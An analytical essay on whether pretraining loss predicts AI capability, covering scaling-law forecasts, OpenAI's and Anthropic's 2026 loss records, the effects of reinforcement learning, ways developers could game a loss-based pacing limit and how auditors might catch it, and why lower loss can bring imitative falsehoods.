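A forecast made before training can't be adjusted to fit the result, so it tests the link more strictly than a correlation does. One method extends the p^k argument. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) assumes that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of its size N. The chance of producing the whole answer is then approximately

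success rate = exp(−c / N^α).

The negative logarithm of the success rate is therefore c / N^α, and a developer can estimate c and α from small models. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a model ten times larger solves it once in 100. The negative logarithm has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in size, the next model will succeed 10% of the time and the one after that 32%. The method requires many attempts per problem because the smallest model would score zero on an ordinary test.

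OpenAI used a similar formula to forecast from compute how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems in HumanEval. The forecast was close for the problems it covered.

Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The following example uses invented figures for a test with four options per question.

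| Training compute (operations) | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 10^21 | 1.30 | 34% |
| 10^22 | 1.20 | 45% |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 0.90 | 91% |

The loss falls by 0.10 with each tenfold increase in compute, so the first step forecasts a loss of 0.90. The S-shaped curve converts that loss to an accuracy of 91%. A straight line through the three accuracies would have given about 69%.

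The small models in this example provide little information about the upper half of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute, to the second step. This assumes that the same curve applies to Llama 3, even though the older models had different training text and a different tokenizer. The forecast extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute, yet it was only slightly below the final score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

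### Why forecasts for multiple-choice tests fail

The second step is weaker. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem through the scoring of individual questions, using five families of public models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the available options reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

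Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.010 and the likeliest wrong option 0.008, while a larger model gives them 0.020 and 0.025. The larger model has doubled the probability of the right answer, but its score on the question drops from 1 to 0. As models improve, they often give the wrong options more probability too, since these are usually plausible phrases on the same subject. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

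Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations needn't cancel out when averaged over questions. An extra 0.01 of probability on a wrong option changes the model's answer only if that option was already close to the top one. They suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. Meta's successful forecast on ARC Challenge shows that forecasting from the average loss can still work, but one benchmark isn't enough to tell how often it does.

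Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, as the loss fell, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

The percentage depends on the models as well as the tasks, because a task too hard for every model in a study will show no trend. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend over the narrow range of losses in another group's models, but showed one over the wider range that Gadre and colleagues used. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Gadre and colleagues also found that the average score over many tasks was easier to predict than the score on any single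 task.

Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions about conversations. The RedPajama models did better when the models were matched by their loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they were matched by their loss on program code.

### Small experiments and long extrapolations

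Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the scaling law for loss holds even for models with as few as 4 million parameters, provided developers thoroughly tune training settings such as the learning rate. The law didn't appear when the researchers tried four or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. It was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

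Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The extra tries take relatively little compute, since training one model with a billion parameters takes as much as training about 65,000 with 4 million.

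Extending the law far beyond the data is still risky. When Lourie and colleagues fitted it to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for E, the loss that remains with unlimited resources. Far enough beyond the data, a comparison between two designs depends mostly on the estimates of E for each.

They encountered this problem when comparing two ways of placing the layers that rescale a transformer's signals. The design that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other if each had its own value of E, but never if both had the same value. They favored the design that did better near the data, which was also easier to tune and is the usual choice today.

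They treat the loss as a sufficient guide to ability when the training text stays the same. A developer can then choose the design that reaches a given loss most cheaply, without forecasting any scores. They don't extend this to comparisons between training texts, where neither the loss nor a forecast of scores is reliable enough.

### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI try to avoid benchmarks by asking how low the loss must be before a reader can't tell the model's writing from a person's. They reason that if nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from those of scientists, the model can do the intellectual work of writing such papers.

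Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities of human text and the model's probabilities. On human text, each token shifts the log of the odds towards "human" by an average equal to the model's excess loss, which is its KL divergence per token. If the judge starts with even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1,

tokens needed ≈ ln 20 / excess loss per token.

Since ln 20 is about 3, the judge needs about 30 tokens if the excess loss is 0.1 and 3,000 if it is 0.001. For the judge to need a 10,000-token paper, the excess loss has to be about 0.0003. A scaling law then gives the training compute needed to reach that loss.

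With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the best model trained with Chinchilla's compute has an excess loss of about 0.24. Reducing that to 0.0003 would take nearly 10^19 times as much compute. Human readers are far worse than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a slowdown factor. If people need 50 times as much text as the ideal judge to decide, an excess loss of 0.015 is low enough, and the compute required falls to about 70 million times Chinchilla's.

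They treat the result as an upper bound, because a model could do useful science while writing in a style that readers immediately recognize as a model's. Reinforcement learning can also make a model useful at a much higher loss. Even a correct bound may therefore be far above the compute needed.

The answer also depends heavily on the constants in the scaling law. In 2024, Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' data and got different constants, including exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for text. With these, the same calculation gives about 500,000 times Chinchilla's compute instead of 70 million times. The law also describes average loss over a broad mixture of text, and the excess loss on scientific papers could be much higher.

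Another problem is that the judge reads text the model wrote, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that this text is good. Suppose the papers come from the earlier lottery between a good model and a noise generator, and the good model matches human writing perfectly. The excess loss is then at most 4.6 per paper, so the formula suggests that the judge would need to read about 6,500 of a paper's 10,000 tokens, even though 99 out of 100 papers are obvious gibberish. Trained models are unlikely to behave like this, but errors that accumulate over a long text could have a similar, smaller effect.

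Passing the test might not be enough for research either. A model that matched the true distribution of papers perfectly would report results as plausible as real ones, but it would have made them up unless it could also run the experiments.

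## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss records show

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small models or from models that anyone can download. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their own base models, including some they hadn't released. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presented OpenAI's figures on November 22. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and a list of objections to relying on the loss.

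### OpenAI's losses on its own code

OpenAI has tracked its models' losses since at least 2019 and has measured them on held-out internal code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote members of the team that built that model calling the company's code the best held-out text they had found, and joking that a model is its loss on that code.

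The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both companies' loss records by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
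| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens, calculated as the exponential of minus the loss. The rise from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra is modest per token, but it compounds over a passage. If the loss falls by 0.15 per token, the true continuation of 100 tokens becomes about 3.3 million times as probable.

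The typical probability also doesn't show how unevenly the difficulty is spread. Suppose four-fifths of the tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets, and each has a loss of 0.05. For the average loss to be 0.91, the remaining fifth must have a loss of 4.35 each, or a probability of 1.3%. For an average of 0.76, their probability must be 2.7%. The whole improvement could therefore come from doubling the probability of the hard tokens. Without the losses on individual tokens, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the hard tokens were design decisions or the names of internal tools.

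### The case for loss as a measure of general ability

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities arise mainly from progress on compression, so the loss should track them better than a collection of tests does. According to 机器之心, he also gives practical reasons for using the loss: it covers a wide range of abilities in a single number, models don't run out of room to improve as they do on ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The loss might also provide early warning of abilities that no existing test measures.

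The warning would be more useful if people knew which abilities to expect at which loss. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), but says he doesn't know what they will be. When the loss falls below 0.693, the typical probability of the right token rises above one half, but the theory gives no reason to expect a new ability at that point.

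In a response that thezvi reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart each capability would appear. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, so the missing part is a way to predict ability from loss. One observation at 0.76 is a weak basis for a forecast at 0.70. It's also hard to attribute the mathematics to the loss alone, because OpenAI's recent models have had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.

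*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names with using the loss as a shared measure. Losses are hard to compare between developers. Unlike the result of a hacking test, a loss doesn't correspond to any particular thing a model can do. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of the code.

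The share of avoidable loss that has been removed depends on the floor. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but 25% if it is 0.30. A model at 0.70 might be close to the best possible predictor of OpenAI's code or still far from it.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 losses. The fit leaves out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a ratio from about four to ten, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one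 year at the later rate.

Scaling laws predict the opposite. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the annual falls should get smaller. Something besides steady growth in compute must have changed, either in how OpenAI trains its models or in how well the test measures them.

The earlier rate is an average over two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As thezvi notes, pretraining loss then changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The record therefore contains something very like a plateau before 2026. Raschka takes the record as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, which is right for 2026.

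One explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the previous two years. On this account, after solving those problems, the company could apply its accumulated research and use its much larger stock of chips in a few quick steps.

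Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes part of the delay to competition. OpenAI was under severe time pressure from rivals, and Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. OpenAI could make faster progress by focusing on post-training than by building on the larger GPT-4.5.

If gw is right, the rate since February 2026 includes a one-time catch-up and may not last. gw offers this as the leading hypothesis, not an established fact, and the timing fits it well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's earlier rate but only a quarter of the later one.

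The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that newer models may train on more code, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code more than their predictions of other text. This is a serious objection, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training text greatly changed what a given loss meant. But a model trained on more code will also be better at programming, so the fall in loss would still reflect a real, though narrower, improvement.

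A change of tokenizer may have distorted the earlier part of the record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If o200k splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 under cl100k, and the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would really be a fall of about 0.05. That would make the earlier decline steeper and the acceleration smaller. The switch to o200k wouldn't explain a bend in 2026, though another tokenizer change could.

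Ord also worried that the shape of the whole curve was a measurement artifact. OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out code, but thezvi doubts that this produced the pattern. Random error would have to be very large to produce it. If the gap between two models' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, as in the earlier example, then 1,000 independent tokens give a standard error of only 0.016, compared with a fall of about 0.14 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. A small set of code could still be unrepresentative in a way that favors recent models, and adding more tokens of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

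### Anthropic's record and models with equal losses

Anthropic measures its models' losses on its own code too. 机器之心 reports these losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
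| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's record starts with Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. The loss then fell by about 0.02 a year, to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Over the next seven months it fell another 0.025, roughly twice as fast. In an update to its analysis, METR judged that the fall in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly than the fall in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. This fits the idea that some of OpenAI's acceleration was catching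 up with Anthropic.

Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a much better guide to capability than training compute, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. His main objection is that the loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. The three Claude Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. The OpenAI models in his comparison differ even more.

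| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before answering. Anyone who ranked these four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, but it scores 12 points below o3.

The same table also contains evidence that loss predicts capability. OpenAI built neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. The loss seems to predict capability reasonably well between models that have had similar post-training, and badly between models that haven't.

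Among Anthropic's recent models, too, lower loss goes with higher AECI scores. The correlation is −0.95 across the seven models from Fable 5 onward. The exceptions are small. For example, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than the August internal model despite a slightly higher loss. But all seven models date from within about half a year, and the later ones probably had better post-training as well as better pretraining. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of the two.

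Comparing the two companies' AECI scores also favors Anthropic, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in its public configuration. The difference in configurations doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models.

### Capability scores without a matching jump

If a capability score depended only on the loss, a sudden change in how fast the loss falls should produce a sudden change in how fast the score rises. This would still be true after smoothly converting the score to a different scale, because the conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. A sevenfold change in slope, for example, would remain sevenfold.

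ECI shows no break in early 2026, and neither does METR's own capability index, MCI, according to Techkoll. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts ECI's break in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time, and when it later began falling faster, there was no corresponding change in capability.

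GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.141 drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points even without any progress in reinforcement learning, but the actual gain was 27. The rate comes from only two models, and ten points near 130 may not represent the same improvement as ten points near 170. Even so, the scores clearly don't rise by a fixed amount for each unit of loss reduction.

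Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5. They think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to try an approach, check it and start again. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing the loss, because a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss. Models can use output tokens freely on ECI and MCI, so those scores reflect both better prediction and better use of output tokens. OpenAI's models could have improved mostly in one of these ways in 2024 and 2025 and mostly in the other in 2026.

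For this to produce a smooth ECI curve, progress in using output tokens would have had to slow at about the time the loss began falling faster. That would be something of a coincidence, though a company with limited researchers and chips might well shift its efforts from one to the other. METR presents the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports. One could test it by making models answer without writing out any reasoning. Their scores should then start rising faster when the loss starts falling faster. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found its models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell, which is some evidence for the hypothesis.

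The industry-wide ECI trend may also obscure differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog page begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. People have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. If so, each company accelerated once, for the same reason, and neither acceleration depended on a faster fall in loss.

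Anthropic's loss record partly supports this. Its loss fell by 0.029 in the 16 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, barely faster than before, while AECI rose by 29 points. But the data for each company are sparse, and AECI rose another 16 points in the five months to November 2026, when Anthropic's loss was also falling faster. The 16-point rise includes an unreleased model, which makes the recent rate look higher than it would with released models alone.

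### Progress at a fixed loss

A regression over many models can estimate how much capability improves apart from the loss. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), used 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the losses of their base models on nine sets of web text, code and other writing, all of it newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The fitted equation has the form

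ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years,

where a and b are constants, the loss is that of the base model, and the last term counts the years up to the finished model's release. If two models have the same loss and one came out a year later, the equation gives the later one 6.9 more points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. It accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI among the 19 models.

The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era. The 6.9 points a year that remained after holding the loss fixed are 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The other half or so accompanied falling loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov used only web text, only code or only the miscellaneous data, and the losses on the three were strongly correlated.

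This is useful evidence against Ord's suspicion that a loss on code mostly reflects a growing emphasis on code. But it comes from other companies' models, so it can't show how much code OpenAI added to its training text in 2026 or how closely that code resembled OpenAI's own code.

The date in the equation stands for everything that improved over time and that the measured loss didn't capture, so the 6.9 points shouldn't all be credited to post-training. These improvements include reinforcement learning, longer answers at test time, and training data closer to the benchmarks. A base model could also gain coverage without a change in loss, which would give reinforcement learning more good answers to strengthen. If the loss on nine data sets is an imperfect measure of a base model's quality, the regression will tend to attribute some of the benefit of better pretraining to the date.

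Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. It might apply least when companies can't improve pretraining and put all their effort into alternatives to it. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is consistent with that possibility, since capability rose by 22 points in about a year at nearly the same loss.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, pretraining still limits what the model can do, and gains at a fixed pretraining loss should eventually run out. If it adds new abilities, the base model's loss is a much weaker guide to how good the finished model can become.

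*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem. But as the number of attempts grew into the dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

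This invented example shows how that can happen. The test has 100 problems, and each figure is the chance that one attempt at a problem gives the correct answer.

| Problems | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy ones | 50% | 95% |
| 20 hard ones | 2% | 30% |
| 20 other hard ones | 2% | 0% |
| 10 very hard ones | 0% | 0% |
| **Whole test, pass@1** | 26% | 54% |
| **Whole test, pass@256** | 90% | 70% |

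Training has doubled the score an ordinary user would see. It has also stopped the model from using some approaches that occasionally worked, so it now solves fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave the trained models' answers relatively high probability, which suggests that training had mostly changed how often the models used ways of reasoning they already had. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers could raise the score even when the model was allowed many attempts.

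But a high score over many attempts can come from luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning kept its advantage over many attempts on some of the tests. However, another language model judged the reasoning, which introduces errors of its own. Guessing also doesn't explain the programming results well, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

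The length of training seems to matter as well. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

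Part of this dispute is about how many attempts a model can need and still count as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a formal sense it can produce any proof. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would find the whole solution about once in a quadrillion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per step to 98%, it finds the whole solution in 36% of attempts. One could say the training drew out skills the model already had, since the base model could already do each step some of the time, but the ability is new for anyone who wants the whole solution.

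If the reward depends only on the final answer, a base model that succeeds once in a quadrillion attempts succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. It would have to learn on shorter problems first, or get credit for single steps. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 200 attempts, which is often enough. A lower loss could therefore make later training much easier without setting a fixed limit on what that training can achieve.

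Experiments on small open models from early 2025 can't establish how this works in systems trained with far more reinforcement learning. The records from OpenAI and Anthropic show large gains at equal loss in practice, but the benchmarks behind AECI don't test whether the base models could have matched those gains if given thousands of attempts.

### Why the two companies' losses aren't comparable

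GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, has a loss of 0.279. Taken at face value, these losses would mean typical probabilities of 40% and 76%, yet the models' AECI scores differ by only 3 points.

Tokenizers account for some of the gap. Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers the loss per token. To explain the whole gap, it would have to produce 3.2 times as many tokens from the same code. That seems too many, so one set of code is probably also more predictable than the other. A codebase full of repeated patterns has lower entropy than a more varied one.

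Restating both records in bits per byte would correct for the different tokenizers, and several OpenAI researchers told Davidmanheim, in reply to his objection, that this adjustment isn't hard. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text. Neither is likely to give its private code to a competitor, and if it did, the code would no longer be reliably held out. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organization could put together a shared test set fairly easily.

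Even then, a model would have an advantage if its training text happened to resemble the shared set. For this reason, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, though this made the results noisier. They trained small models with each combination of the training methods and public data sets typical of 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better methods for a 3.7-fold gain.

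If the same is true at the leading companies, most of their progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which also make a loss on fixed text hard to interpret. This affects comparisons within one company too, because OpenAI surely changed its training data between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Measuring loss on a range of data sets, like Ivanov's nine, may partly solve the problem, because a fall in loss on many kinds of new text is much harder to attribute to a change in the training mixture than a fall on one company's code.

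### How a developer could make its loss look worse

Until now, developers have had good reason to measure loss accurately, since they used it to guide their own research. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can better understand and monitor their models. Under such an agreement, a company that wanted to keep going would benefit from a strong model with a high recorded loss, so it would have less reason to measure the loss accurately.

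The simplest example, used by Ivanov and also by Larsen and colleagues, is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious version would make these words very improbable instead. Suppose they account for one token in 1,000 and the loss on each is 100 higher. The model's average loss then rises by 0.1, equal to two-thirds of the drop in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

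A developer could also flatten all the model's probabilities, for example by halving its logits. If the model gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these would become 0.75 and 0.25. If the original probabilities were accurate, the average loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, and doubling the logits would restore the original probabilities.

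An inspector could catch tricks this crude, but 机器之心 reports subtler ones from Kaplan's post. Developers could change how they reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, a normal step that lowers the loss. They could add a second training objective or switch to one that doesn't predict the next token, such as text diffusion. They could let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Or they could move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. In each case the finished model might be just as good.

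Kaplan argues that these changes would barely harm a company, because neither customers nor staff use the pretraining loss for anything they care about. To get a worse score on an index like ECI, a company would have to make its product worse or misreport the results. He also warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. He thinks such models may be more dangerous, partly because of Anthropic's misalignment scores for models of different sizes.

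People disagree about how serious a problem manipulation is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the capabilities people care about. Davidmanheim replied that the loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, although deliberately sabotaging it on a known data set would be trivial. Both can be right, because a developer has many ways to manipulate the loss but even more ways to inflate a benchmark score.

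Larsen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors read the training code and examine the data. The auditors could also briefly train the model to predict the test text and measure how far its loss falls. This would expose flattened probabilities or a missing letter, since a little training repairs both.

Cases are harder to judge when a company has a good reason for the change, as it might with the gap-filling objectives that Zeng and colleagues tested or the stronger weight decay that Han and colleagues used. A developer that adopted either method might simply be building a better model, and an auditor who saw its loss go up would have no clear way to decide whether that was gaming.

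## Truthfulness and alignment as the loss falls

Even an accurately measured loss doesn't show whether a model tells the truth or behaves as its makers intend. Better prediction may help, because it usually brings more knowledge. It may also do harm, because people's writing contains mistakes, lies and stories about machines that kill people, and a better predictor reproduces these more accurately.

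### Learning to repeat a superstition

Suppose 60% of people who write about what happens if you smash a mirror say you get seven years of bad luck, and 40% say the glass breaks. Three models might treat the question as follows.

| Model | Probability of "bad luck" | Probability of "the glass breaks" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know which answer is more common | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
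| Matches the text | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mostly truthful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.82 |

When a superstition is the most common answer in the training text, training to predict that text favors a model that assigns each answer the probability it has in the text, and strongly penalizes a truthful model. If the favored model always gives its most probable answer, it repeats the superstition every time.

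*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and contrasts them with mistakes that come from poor learning. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. A lower loss should make multiplication mistakes rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest GPT-3 model did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, with true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For instance, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

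Some of this gap reflects how the test worked. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favored small models that said little of substance. They had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right, which made the test harder for that model. But larger models in other families did worse too, and larger models did better on questions that were worded the same way but didn't involve misconceptions. Imitation is therefore a good explanation for much of the trend.

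A better predictor should also be better at recognizing what kind of text it is continuing. Medical reference books contain fewer superstitions than web forums, so a suitable prompt could bring out more accurate answers. In this experiment, however, changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, which was at most 21% of the time.

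### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to find more tasks on which models get worse as their training loss falls. They tested the entries on models covering a 100,000-fold range of training compute, gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions, and suggested four causes for the worse performance.

| Suspected cause | Example |
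|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Repeating a sentence exactly, including the typo "prios" |
| The model imitates errors in human reasoning | Concluding that P is false, given "if P then Q" and that Q is false |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answering a question to which someone has added the word "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt mislead the model | Judging whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won |

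Only one winning task was classified as imitation of errors. But correcting the misspelling "prios" also follows from good prediction, since the correct spelling is far more common in ordinary text. The model fails because the user wants something other than the most likely continuation.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, scores fell as models grew, then rose again once they were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, scores on every task that had shown inverse scaling either followed this U shape or stayed flat. An easy distractor task could explain the U shape. Medium-sized models may have learned to answer questions but not to notice the added "not", while larger ones could do both.

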